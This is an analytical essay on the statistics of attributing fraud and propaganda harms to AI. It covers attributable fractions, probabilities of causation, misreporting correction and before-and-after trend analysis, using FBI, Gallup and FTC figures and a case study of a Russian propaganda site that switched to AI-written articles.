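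After adjusting, the analyst has to choose the right formula. Suppose a fair comparison shows that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.2, with skill explaining the rest of the difference. Without AI, the 90 AI successes would have been 75, so AI added 15, or 6.5 percent of all successes. Levin's formula gives 5.7 percent because it assumes that, without AI, the AI attempts would have succeeded at the same rate as the others. The version based on AI's share of successes gives the correct figure, 39 percent × (0.2 ÷ 1.2) = 6.5 percent. Erren and Morfeld (2011), in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work*, criticise British estimates of work-related cancer for sometimes putting adjusted ratios into Levin's formula, and cite simulations in which that mistake produced errors of around 20 percent.

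They also object to attributing breast cancers to shift work when an expert panel had classified it only as "probably" carcinogenic. A fraction calculated before anyone has established cause and effect can look much more certain than the evidence behind it. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* points out that the same arithmetic could absurdly attribute heart disease to visits to the doctor.

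### Frauds that AI only brought forward

Suppose a phone scam gang is working through a long list of numbers. Without AI, it would reach a certain woman in October, and she would pay. With AI handling some of the work, it reaches her in March, and she pays then. AI contributed to her loss, but she would have been a victim by the end of the year anyway.

Greenland and Robins distinguish two kinds of case that "attributable" can cover. An excess case would not have occurred by the end of the period without the exposure. An etiologic case is one the exposure helped cause, even if it only made the outcome happen sooner. Every excess case is etiologic, but the woman's case is etiologic but not excess. If the analyst stopped counting in June, her case would also be an excess case.

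Their main example is a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Over 20 years, 24 of them develop leukaemia, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The excess fraction is 6 out of 24, or 25 percent. The etiologic fraction, which is the share of cases that radiation helped cause, could be the same or much higher, because two different biological explanations fit these numbers. Radiation might have caused mutations in six men and left the rest unharmed, in which case the etiologic fraction is also 25 percent. Or it might have brought on every case five years early, including six that would otherwise have occurred after the 20-year period. Then radiation harmed all 24 men, and the etiologic fraction is 100 percent. A larger study would not settle which explanation is true, because both predict the same counts.

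The scam example has the same ambiguity. Of the 90 successful scams involving AI, 30 are excess, but the totals don't show whether AI was irrelevant to the other 60 or made some of them happen sooner. If AI never prevents or delays a scam, it played a causal part in 30 to 90 successful scams, or 13 to 39 percent of the total. The AI-involved share is therefore an upper limit on AI's causal role, even though it greatly overstates the harm that would disappear without AI.

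The AI-attributable share counts only excess cases, so it suits questions about how many frauds will happen by a certain date but is a poor measure when timing matters. Over a long enough period, it can fall to zero. Greenland and Robins point out that rabies caused no excess deaths among Americans born in 1860 if one counts deaths over 120 years, since everyone in that generation died anyway. They suggest measuring the lost time directly, such as in years of life. For the woman on the gang's list, the harm AI added is seven months without her money. For a biological attack, a delay of ten years could matter a great deal because it might allow time to develop a vaccine.

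### Causes that overlap and causes that need each other

Some harms would have happened through a second cause if the first had been absent. For example, a scammer using a cloned voice might empty a man's bank account on Monday, but a fake email from his bank would have led to the same loss on Thursday. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, call causes redundant when either would have been enough to produce the outcome. Redundancy includes pre-emption, in which one cause acts before the other can, and over-determination, in which both are complete at the same moment.

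Their hypothetical example shows how redundant causes can make a risk ratio understate a factor's contribution. It compares 100 people with a genetic deletion to 100 otherwise identical people without it. After 12 years, five people in the first group and three in the second have liver cancer, an observed risk ratio of 1.7. The deletion contributed to three of the five cancers in the first group. One of those three people would have developed cancer by the end of the study anyway, because they later met all the conditions for a different route to the disease, involving hepatitis C and alcohol. The other two people in the group with cancer would have fallen ill when they did even without the deletion. Comparing all five cancers with only those two gives a ratio of 2.5.

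If a criminal would have used another method without AI, that method is also a backup cause. Because of this substitution, AI's attributable share can be small even when the criminal used AI to cause the harm. When either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm, the but-for test gives both a share of zero, as it would for all five asbestos mines.

Other causes work only in combination, and then their shares can add up to more than 100 percent. Suppose criminals make 1,000 calls using both a cloned voice and leaked details about the victim's family, and 100 succeed. If they had used only the voice, only the details, or neither, 20 would have succeeded. Removing either the voice or the details would therefore prevent 80 scams. Each cause has an attributable share of 80 percent, and the shares add up to 160 percent because both include the same 80 scams.

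Greenland and Robins note that among people exposed to both asbestos and smoking, the fractions of lung cancer attributable to each add up to more than 100 percent. If a court made each responsible party pay its own fraction, a victim could receive more than the total loss. So even if 80 percent of certain frauds are attributable to AI, weak data protection and slow banks may still account for more than 20 percent.

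Epidemiologists can make the shares add up. Erren and Morfeld recommend a method by Eide and Gefeller that averages each cause's contribution over the possible orders of removal. Removing the cloned voice first prevents 80 scams, and removing the leaked details then prevents none. In the opposite order, removing the details prevents 80 and removing the voice prevents none. Each cause therefore gets an average share of 40 percent, and the other 20 percent is attributed to neither. This may be a fair way to divide a bill, but the 40 percent figure would mislead a government considering a ban on voice cloning, which would prevent 80 of the 100 scams in this example.

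### Whether AI caused one particular fraud

The share of harm attributable to AI across a population cannot establish whether AI caused a particular loss, such as the bail money a man sent to someone posing as his granddaughter. Vineis and Kriebel (2006), in *Causal models in epidemiology*, make the same distinction for smoking. Doctors cannot attribute any single lung cancer to the patient's smoking, yet the epidemic would not have occurred without cigarettes.

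The estimate depends on what is known about the case. If AI never prevents a scam, a successful scam picked at random from the example has a 13 percent chance of having needed AI. The chance rises to 33 percent if the scam is known to have used AI, and it might be higher still if the victim had previously hung up on three callers with unfamiliar voices.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity for this question, the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have happened without a cause, given that both the cause and the outcome did happen. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how closely data can determine it. Write P1 for the probability of success with AI and P0 for the probability without it. If there is no confounding and AI raises the success rate, the probability of necessity lies between

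(P1 − P0) / P1 and the smaller of 1 and (1 − P0) / P1

The lower limit is the same as (RR − 1)/RR. In the scam example the limits are 33 percent and 100 percent.

The range is wide because AI might also prevent some frauds. A cloned voice with an odd accent could alert a victim who would have believed a sobbing stranger on a bad line. The 30 added scams are a net figure. AI might have caused 30 and prevented none, caused 50 and prevented 20, or caused all 90 and prevented 60. The probability of necessity is 33 percent only in the first case. An analyst who uses the simple fraction as a probability for a single case has to assume that there is no confounding and that AI never prevents a fraud. Tian and Pearl complain that researchers rarely state these assumptions.

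Courts often require a risk ratio above 2 before they hold someone responsible, because the probability that the exposure was necessary for the harm must then be more than 50 percent. With a ratio of 1.5, an AI fraud victim's claim would fail that test. But this would not show that AI probably made no difference, since the true probability could be as high as 100 percent.

Better data can narrow the range greatly. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over a man who died after taking a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. The trial alone suggests a probability of only 12.5 percent that the drug caused his death. But the court also has records of 2,000 patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. Two of the 1,000 who took it died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it.

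Combining the records with the trial shows that the drug is harmful, although the records alone make it look protective. If none of the 2,000 patients had taken the drug, the trial's rate implies that 28 would have died. The 28 deaths among patients who avoided the drug account for all of those expected deaths. Both deaths among the drug's users must therefore be due to the drug, apart from sampling error, and the probability of necessity is 100 percent. The numbers are contrived, but the method is general. Trials of AI assistance could likewise reveal more about individual cases if researchers could combine them with good records of what criminals choose to do.

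When AI never prevents fraud but confounding is present, Tian and Pearl give an exact correction. It adds to the simple fraction

(success rate of attempts without AI − success rate if nobody used AI) / (proportion of all attempts that used AI and succeeded)

In the case where AI's real effect was a factor of 1.2, attempts without AI succeed 2 percent of the time, but the overall success rate if nobody used AI would be 2.15 percent, because AI users are more skilled than average. Successful AI attempts make up 0.9 percent of all attempts. The correction is therefore (2 − 2.15) ÷ 0.9, or about −17 percentage points, which lowers the probability of necessity from 33 to 17 percent.

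Analysts who know only some of the causal relationships can still narrow the limits on the probability of causation. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) presents a method that uses each known relationship to rule out some counterfactual possibilities.

### Rare events and models of another world

Climate scientists face the same problem when people ask whether greenhouse gas emissions caused a particular heatwave. They calculate the "fraction of attributable risk", which is 1 − P0/P1, where P1 is the probability of such an event in the present climate and P0 is its probability in a world without the emissions. They adapted this measure from the epidemiologists' fraction among the exposed, which is the same formula in different notation.

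An epidemiologist can estimate the probabilities by comparing thousands of smokers with thousands of non-smokers. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017) points out that there is only one Earth, so climate researchers cannot observe a sample of worlds with and without emissions. They instead run climate models many times under each set of conditions and estimate how often the weather event occurs.

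Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, revisit the European heatwave of 2003. They define the event as a summer more than 1.6°C warmer than normal across Europe. An earlier study had estimated that such a summer occurs once in 100 to 1,000 years with human influence on the climate, and once in 350 to 2,500 years without it. For illustration, Hannart and colleagues pick 125 years with human influence and 1,250 years without it. The yearly probability is then 0.008 with human influence (P1) and 0.0008 without it (P0), so the attributable fraction, 1 − P0/P1, is 0.9. They argue that this fraction can serve as a probability of necessity here, because the modeller sets the emissions, which rules out confounding, and because emissions are unlikely to prevent a heatwave.

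The same figures also give the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event in a case where neither was present. For the 2003 heatwave it is less than 1 percent, because emissions made such a summer ten times as likely but still very unlikely in any given year. If the event is instead "at least one such summer in 200 years", and the yearly probabilities stay constant, the probability of necessity and the probability of sufficiency are both about 0.8. Hannart and colleagues suggest that necessity matters most when assigning blame for something that has happened, and that planners should also consider sufficiency. An analyst studying biological attacks would likewise have to choose between measuring the risk in one year and the risk over several decades.

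Estimates are also less reliable when events are rare. Suppose an event occurs in 10 of 100 simulations with the cause and in none of 100 without it. The estimated risk ratio is infinite and the estimated attributable fraction is 100 percent. But an event with a probability of 3 percent would be absent from all 100 simulations about one time in twenty. If P0 were 3 percent, the attributable fraction would be only 70 percent. *Quantifying statistical uncertainty* therefore recommends methods that can produce a confidence interval when the estimate of P0 is zero.

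The calculation is only as reliable as the model behind it. The National Academies' *The Science of Extreme Event Attribution* (2026) reports that confidence is highest for extreme heat and cold, and lowest for events such as thunderstorms and tornadoes, which depend on small-scale processes that global models represent poorly. Models of AI-assisted catastrophes are probably less reliable than climate models, because climate modellers can use the same laws of physics to simulate the world with and without human-caused warming, whereas someone modelling a world without AI has to predict what attackers and defenders would have done.

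## Counting AI-involved fraud

To estimate how much fraud is due to AI, an analyst first needs to know how much fraud involves AI. Police forces and pollsters get this figure mainly from victims, who often don't know which tools the criminals used.

### From a fake advert to an official total

The City of London Police (2026), the UK's lead force for fraud, describe a victim who invested after seeing a social media video that appeared to show a celebrity promoting the opportunity. A website showed the victim apparent profits, and the criminals encouraged further payments. The victim only later found warnings suggesting that the video had been made with AI.

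Without those warnings, the case might have gone into the records as an ordinary investment fraud. Victims can also recognise AI only when they see or hear what it produced. If the same gang used a chatbot to translate its messages or choose its targets, the victim would have no way of knowing. People also mistakenly attribute hand-edited videos to AI.

The victim then has to tell someone. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed American adults about scams in their households in 2025. Victims reported 79 percent of the scams to at least one organisation, most often a bank, but only 13 percent to federal law enforcement or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Victims who told nobody usually didn't expect a report to get their money back, and more than half were unsure where to report. Federal agencies received reports of 3 percent of scams that cost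 less than $125 and 20 percent of those that cost $2,000 or more.

Under-reporting makes a total too small, but it distorts a share only if some kinds of victim report more often than others. Suppose the victims of 112 out of 1,000 scams believe AI was involved. If 13 percent of both these victims and the others report, the authorities receive 130 reports, about 15 of them mention AI, and the share is still 11 percent. But these victims may be more likely to report, perhaps because a cloned voice is so alarming. If 20 percent of them report, compared with 12 percent of the others, the authorities receive almost the same number of reports, but 17 percent of them mention AI.

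Next, an agency has to label the reports. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints from the public, and its analysts review them "as appropriate" and add descriptive data. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) defines a complaint as "AI Related" if its information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The label therefore depends on what the complaint mentions, not on whether the criminal used AI. A complaint about losing money on a fake "AI trading robot" could qualify even if the robot was just a web page with invented profits. A deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a person) might go uncounted if the victim described it as "a video of a famous investor".

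Finally, the FBI adds up the cases. Because some people complain more than once, it removes duplicate losses as far as it can. It also warns that labels and loss figures may change as investigations proceed.

### The FBI's count for 2025

The AI label is new, and the FBI has no equivalent count for 2023 or 2024. Its figures for 2025 confirm the amounts in press reports, and dividing them by the totals gives these shares:

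| | AI-related | All | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 22,364 | 1,008,597 | 2.2% |
| Losses | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud complaints | 4,356 | 72,984 | 6.0% |
| Investment fraud losses | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud losses | $30 million | $3.0 billion | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence fraud losses | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |

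Investment fraud accounts for 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Calls that imitate a relative in trouble, like the one from the supposed granddaughter, account for much less. The FBI puts losses from these "distress scams" at just over $5 million.

The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud causes large losses with or without AI, and it makes up a larger share of AI-related complaints, so the difference doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal. Within investment fraud, the gap is proportionally much smaller, at about $145,000 compared with $118,500. Even that gap could arise because people who lose more write longer complaints and so are more likely to mention AI.

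The breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI-related complaints, but it includes $799 million of the losses. Copyright and counterfeiting has the highest AI-related share of losses, at 38 percent, from just 63 complaints. One possible reason is that a complaint about an AI company copying someone's work would fit the label's definition.

Labels can also overlap. The FBI labeled about $659 million of the AI-related losses as cryptocurrency-related too, so an article about AI crime and another about crypto crime could include the same money.

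The FBI compares the $632 million with total investment fraud losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the figures would be the same if victims had noticed every use of AI and most investment fraudsters had not used it.

In the financial year 2025–26, the City of London Police received 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor, with losses of £9.6 million. According to the City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million a day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026), investment fraud alone accounted for 34,673 reports and £879.8 million of losses in the 2025 calendar year. Even if all the AI reports had concerned investment fraud, they would make up roughly 3 percent of those reports and 1 percent of the losses, compared with American shares of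 6 and 7 percent. The comparison is rough because the two British periods overlap by only nine months, and differences in how the agencies record AI could easily explain much of the gap between the countries.

At the other extreme, INTERPOL (2026) announced in August that AI was "enabling 55 per cent of reported cybercrimes across Africa". Its *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey answered by 36 of 49 African member countries and on data from private companies. Investigators and security firms can detect AI that victims never notice, but they may differ in what they count as AI. The word "enabling" also suggests that the crimes depended on AI, which a count of cases cannot establish.

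### Gallup's 12 percent

A survey can reach victims who never contacted the authorities. Gallup questioned 5,173 adults in January and February 2026. It defined a scam as someone being deceived into losing money, and excluded identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless the criminal had personally tricked the victim. Of those surveyed, 472 said that they or someone in their household had lost money this way in 2025. Gallup asked them about the household's most costly scam, and 12% said it involved AI or a deepfake.

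The respondents had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, and Gallup warns that victims may find it hard to detect. About four in ten were describing something that had happened to another member of their household. Gallup gives a margin of sampling error of 5.2 percentage points for this group, but that is the maximum, which applies to shares near 50 percent. For a share of 12 percent, the margin is about 3.4 points, so the range is roughly 9 to 15 percent.

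Even the bottom of that range is four times the FBI's 2.2 percent, probably in large part because Gallup asked everyone about AI, whereas the FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if AI comes up in it. A direct question reminds people of things they would otherwise leave out, though it may also encourage guessing.

The two sources also cover different events. The FBI's million complaints include data breaches, harassment and threats of violence, as well as scams. The FBI classes 452,868 of them as "cyber-enabled fraud". Even if every AI-related complaint belonged to that group, they would make up only 4.9 percent of it, so the wider range of crimes explains only part of the gap.

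The FBI also receives reports of larger losses, averaging about $20,700 per complaint, while the scams in Gallup's survey had a mean loss of $5,578 and a median of $500. The AI share in the FBI's data will be too low for scams in general if AI is more common in small scams, and too high if it is more common in large ones. The data from either source don't show which is the case.

Gallup estimates that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025. The 12 percent is a share of scams, not of losses, so applying it to this total assumes that scams involving AI cost the same on average as the others. That calculation would give $8 billion of AI fraud, nine times the FBI's figure. The $68 billion is also very uncertain. Gallup multiplied the number of adults by the 5.8 percent who said they had personally been scammed and by their average loss of $4,371. A few very large losses can greatly change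 that average, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion.

### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose criminals use AI in 400 of 1,000 successful scams. Victims recognise it in a quarter of those, which gives 100 correct reports. In the other 600 scams, 2 percent of victims wrongly blame AI, which adds 12. In a survey, victims would then report AI in 112 of the 1,000 scams, or about 11 percent, when the true share is 40 percent.

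Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with imperfect medical tests. They call the proportion of real cases that a test detects its sensitivity, here 25 percent, and the proportion of non-cases it correctly clears its specificity, here 98 percent. The observed share is then

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

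In the example, that is (0.112 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.25 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.092 ÷ 0.23, which recovers the 40 percent.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. Another study had checked a rapid test of this kind against a more reliable laboratory test and found a sensitivity of about 94 percent and specificity of about 97 percent. The correction lowered the estimated share with HIV to 2.4 percent, because even a good test can produce as many false positives as true positives when a condition is rare.

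The corrected figure was also very uncertain, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself. Most of that uncertainty arose because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected women, too few to estimate the test's false positive rate precisely.

There is no laboratory test for AI use in fraud. A researcher would need a sample of scams where investigators had established whether the criminals used AI, perhaps from seized computers or confessions, and would then have to ask the victims what they had noticed. Gangs that get caught may be unusually careless, so their victims might recognise AI more often than most victims do. The results would also go out of date as fakes became more convincing. Victims probably notice a strange-looking video more often than a machine-written message, so each kind of AI use would need its own rates. Edwards and colleagues suggest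 that a lack of information on sensitivity and specificity may be the largest barrier to using the correction, even in medicine.

Without such data, an analyst can only try different assumptions. For Gallup's 12 percent, they give very different answers:

| AI scams in which victims recognise AI | Other scams in which they wrongly report it | True AI-involved share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 11% |
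| 50% | 2% | 21% |
| 25% | 2% | 43% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 2% | Impossible |

The last row is impossible because, even if every scam had used AI, only 10 percent of victims would have reported it. Edwards and colleagues point out that analysts can discard such combinations, but those that remain still give a wide range of estimates. If victims recognise half of AI scams, raising the false alarm rate from 2 to 10 percent lowers the estimated true share from 21 to 5 percent.

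The FBI's much lower share is also compatible with a high true share. If 5 percent of complaints about AI-assisted crimes mentioned AI, and no other complaints did, a true share of 44 percent would produce the FBI's 2.2 percent.

### How much of the 12 percent AI might have added

Suppose Gallup's respondents were all correct. The 12 percent is a share of successful scams, so an analyst can multiply it by (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the risk ratio, to estimate the share attributable to AI. Gallup did not measure how much AI raises a scam's chance of success, so the ratios below are assumptions. The last column uses the 43 percent from the previous table.

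| Risk ratio | Attributable share if AI was in 12% of successful scams | Attributable share if AI was in 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.2 | 2% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 29% |

These figures assume that criminals would have attempted the same scams without AI, and they are shares of scams, not of money lost.

Under that assumption, the share of scams that actually used AI is an upper bound on the share attributable to it. But victims report only the AI they noticed, so the reported share is a safe upper bound only if they notice all of it, including any used behind the scenes. For example, if AI was actually in 43 percent of scams and tripled their chance of success, 29 percent would be attributable to AI, more than twice the share Gallup found.

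SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, calls the FBI's $893 million figure "a floor, not a ceiling". This is plausible for losses in cases that involved AI, since victims probably overlook AI more often than they wrongly suspect it, and many never file a complaint. But the losses AI caused could be lower than $893 million, because AI added nothing to the losses of victims who would have paid just as much without it.

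### Headlines and a $40 billion forecast

Journalists sometimes drop the remaining qualifications. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reported that $632 million of investment losses "was confirmed to be AI-assisted fraud", but the FBI had written only of complaints with a "reported AI-nexus". The ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds most U.S. adults were scammed in 2025* (2026) said that more than two in three adults were scammed that year. Gallup's figure was 6 percent, and two-thirds was the proportion who called scams a major threat.

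A figure for all fraud can be misreported as a figure for AI fraud. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI might help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. Auto Finance News described these totals as "losses tied to gen AI".

Deloitte's starting figure of $12.3 billion is almost the whole of the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2023, $12.5 billion, including cases in which nobody used AI. Deloitte took its fraud categories from the FBI's data for that year, when the FBI did not track AI, so the figure cannot be a count of AI fraud. When the FBI did count AI-related losses two years later, it found less than $0.9 billion.

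To project growth after 2023, Deloitte gave each of the FBI's 26 types of crime a "generative AI fraud risk" score and expected growth rates until 2027. It based these on historical trends and the opinions of its own fraud specialists, and prepared conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for the adoption of generative AI. Its note on the method does not list the scores or the rates. Biometric Update reported that the conservative scenario reached about $22 billion, little more than half of the headline figure of $40 billion. Deloitte gives an annual growth rate of 32 percent, but that would turn $12.3 billion into about $37 billion after four years. Reaching $40 billion would take 34 percent.

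So far, the forecast has been quite accurate for total losses. Growth of 32 percent a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. But this is weak evidence about AI. Reported losses had already grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or about 44 percent a year, and generative AI tools were not widely available for most of that time. Someone who ignored AI and expected growth to slow could have made the same prediction.

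The forecast shows that Deloitte's specialists expected fraud losses to rise quickly and thought some types of fraud were more exposed to generative AI than others. It doesn't establish that AI will cause $40 billion of fraud, or the $28 billion increase. The $18 billion gap between the conservative scenario and the headline figure doesn't measure AI's contribution either, because both assume that criminals adopt generative AI. To estimate that contribution, Deloitte would have needed a scenario in which criminals had no generative AI, with a defensible growth rate.

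## Comparing harm before and after AI arrives

Deloitte's forecast lacked a growth rate for fraud without AI. An analyst could take one from the years before criminals had generative AI, extend that trend to estimate how much fraud would have happened without AI, and compare the estimate with what did happen. Victims often can't tell whether a fraud involved AI, but this method doesn't require anyone to know. But the result depends heavily on how the analyst extends the trend.

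### Extending the old trend

Statisticians call this method an interrupted time series. Suppose a country's police record 200, 220, 240 and 260 phone frauds in four successive years. Criminals then get voice-cloning tools, and police record 310 and 345 frauds in the next two years. Frauds were already rising by 20 a year, and on that trend they would have reached 280 and then 300. The excess is therefore 30 frauds in the first year and 45 in the second. A simple before-and-after comparison of 260 with 345 would attribute 85 frauds to cloning, because it ignores the earlier trend.

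With more data, researchers estimate this by regression. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, gives the usual model. In its simplest form it is

harm = β0 + β1 × time + β2 × after + β3 × time since the change

where "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. In the example, β1 is the old trend of 20 frauds a year, β2 is the immediate jump of 30, and β3 is the 15 by which the yearly increase has grown. Analysts usually also have to adjust for the tendency of neighbouring months or years to resemble each other, as *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* explains. Otherwise the result can look more certain than it is.

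The excess measures AI's effect only under these assumptions:

- The change has a clear starting date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, recommend the method for measures that begin at a well-defined time.
- The old trend would have continued. Lopez Bernal and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance what kind of effect they expect, and complain that many skip this step.
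- Nothing else that affects the harm changed at the same time. *Evaluating the impact of the National Health Insurance Fund oncology benefits package*, a study of cancer treatment in Nairobi, calls the method valid only on this condition.
- The records measure the same thing throughout.

### Adding a comparison group

Suppose banks in the same country introduced instant payments just as voice cloning arrived. The trend alone cannot separate the two effects. A neighbouring country also introduced instant payments, but cloning tools handle its language badly. Frauds there rose by 60, from 180 to 240, over the same two years. Subtracting that from the first country's rise of 85 gives an estimate of 25 frauds a year due to cloning, compared with 45 using the trend alone.

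This method is called difference-in-differences. It can remove the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, but it has its own assumptions:

- Without AI, harm in the two groups would have changed by the same amount. Similar trends in earlier years make this more believable but cannot prove it.
- AI does not affect the comparison group. If gangs abandoned the neighbouring country to make cloned calls in the first one, frauds in the neighbour would fall and the estimate would be too high.
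- No other change affects only one of the groups.

The effect of AI as a whole is hard to measure by comparing harm before and after it arrived. Chatbots spread across much of the world within months, which left few unaffected groups for comparison, and criminals adopted them gradually, so there is no clear date when a change in harm should appear. A single organisation that switched to AI on a known day is easier to study.

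### A propaganda site that switched to AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that looked like an American news site but had fictional journalists. It published invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among thousands of ordinary articles that made it look genuine. Tens of thousands of social media users and some members of the US Congress repeated its false story that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts.

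Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied the ordinary articles almost word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. From that day the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles elsewhere. One article included a note attributing its text to OpenAI's GPT-3. Other leaked notes contained instructions to favour Republicans or to sound cynical about NATO, and showed that the operators also used AI to score articles for importance.

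The researchers downloaded a nearly complete archive of the site before the BBC exposed it in December 2023. They analysed the 22,889 articles the site published from April to November that year.

DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day after the switch as in its busier period before it. Output had fallen sharply in the two months before the switch, so a comparison with those months would have exaggerated the increase. Wack and colleagues also tested for a sudden break in weekly output at the switch and found a statistically significant one, but such tests usually rely most on the weeks nearest the date, which here include the lull. The lull could also mean that the operators were reorganising the site in other ways, and the researchers say they cannot rule out other internal changes.

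To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues used software that sorts words into 28 topics and estimates how much of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is higher when its content is spread over more topics. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This means that individual articles became more mixed on average, which could happen even if the site as a whole covered the same subjects as before. Wack and colleagues conclude that AI helped the site cover more subjects, which is plausible because it was now also taking articles from Fox News and translated Russian media.

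The subjects DC Weekly covered changed after it switched to AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October, and the score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, less than three weeks after the switch, so war news might explain the increases. The researchers adjusted for mentions of Israel and Ukraine and still found a sizeable increase. A comparison group would have helped, because if guns and crime had also become more common in the outlets DC Weekly used to copy, AI would explain less of the change.

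Finally, the researchers tested persuasiveness in an experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly picked ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period, and asked participants how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. Articles from both periods increased agreement substantially. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Credibility ratings differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time.

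This is good evidence that the switch did not ruin the articles, though an experiment with ten articles from each period could have missed a modest difference. The comparison is also fairly demanding, because the older articles mostly came from partisan outlets that already wrote for a sympathetic audience.

The study did not measure how many people read the site or whether it changed their beliefs. Researchers gave survey participants an article to read, whereas real readers had to come across it. Extra articles may also add little if readers' attention is the limit. Most of the extra articles were background material. Publishing 2.4 times as many ordinary articles may make a site look more like a newspaper, but it doesn't mean the site spread 2.4 times as many fabricated stories about Ukraine.

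We also don't know what the operators would have done without AI. Copying an article takes very little time, so perhaps they could have doubled their output by copying from more sites. Wack and colleagues offer a partial answer, which is that the few sites with the right slant published a limited number of articles, while AI could add that slant to mainstream news. But the operators might have hired writers instead, and the archive can't show whether they would have. The 2.4 is therefore a fairly good measure of how output changed at one site, but a much weaker measure of the harm AI added.

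### Fraud losses reported to the FTC

The FTC's fraud database combines reports from the public with complaints from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), the FTC's testimony to Congress, put reported losses at $15.9 billion in 2025, 27 percent more than the $12.5 billion for 2024 in the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). The FTC later described the increase as about 25 percent, probably because late reports had raised the 2024 total, which the FTC (2025) had already put at about $12.8 billion in December 2025.

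The FBI's AI label is too new to compare with earlier years, so the comparison has to use all fraud. Those earlier years make AI a less plausible explanation for the 27 percent increase.

| Year | Reported losses | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1.8 billion | |
| 2020 | $3.3 billion | Pandemic; FBI complaints added; new reporting website |
| 2021 | More than $6 billion | More international data; growth in cryptocurrency payments |
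| 2022 | Nearly $9 billion | ChatGPT released on 30 November |
| 2023 | Over $10 billion | |
| 2024 | $12.5 billion | Proportion of reports with a loss rises from 27 to 38 percent |
| 2025 | $15.9 billion | 70 new data sources |

Fraud losses rose by 83 percent in 2020, by more than 70 percent in 2021 and by roughly 50 percent in 2022. Growth has been slower in every year since ChatGPT appeared, but it might have slowed even more without AI, so the slowdown doesn't show that AI reduced fraud. Any estimate of AI's effect depends on the trend assumed without AI, and several trends fit the data. The table below rounds the 2021, 2022 and 2023 figures to $6 billion, $9 billion and $10 billion.

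| Assumed trend without AI | Projected losses in 2025 | Actual minus projected |
|---|---|---|
| No growth after 2022 | $9.0 billion | +$6.9 billion |
| Growth continues at its 2022–2023 rate (11% a year) | $12.3 billion | +$3.6 billion |
| Straight line fitted to 2019–2023 | $14.9 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Straight line fitted to 2019–2022 | $16.0 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Straight line fitted to 2020–2022 | $17.5 billion | −$1.6 billion |
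| Growth continues at its 2019–2022 rate (71% a year) | $45.0 billion | −$29.1 billion |

The second and third rows assume that AI had no effect until 2024, which is possible if criminals took a year to adopt it. The last row is hard to believe, since few things grow by 71 percent a year for long, but it comes from the same kind of calculation as Deloitte's forecast. Someone who chose a trend after seeing the results could support almost any conclusion.

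A longer series might narrow the choice. The losses reported by the FBI were about $1 billion in 2015, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, and reached $4.2 billion in 2020. At that growth rate, about 33 percent a year, they would have reached roughly $18 billion in 2025, about $3 billion less than the FBI recorded. But some of that gap could have arisen in 2021 and 2022, before criminals made much use of generative AI.

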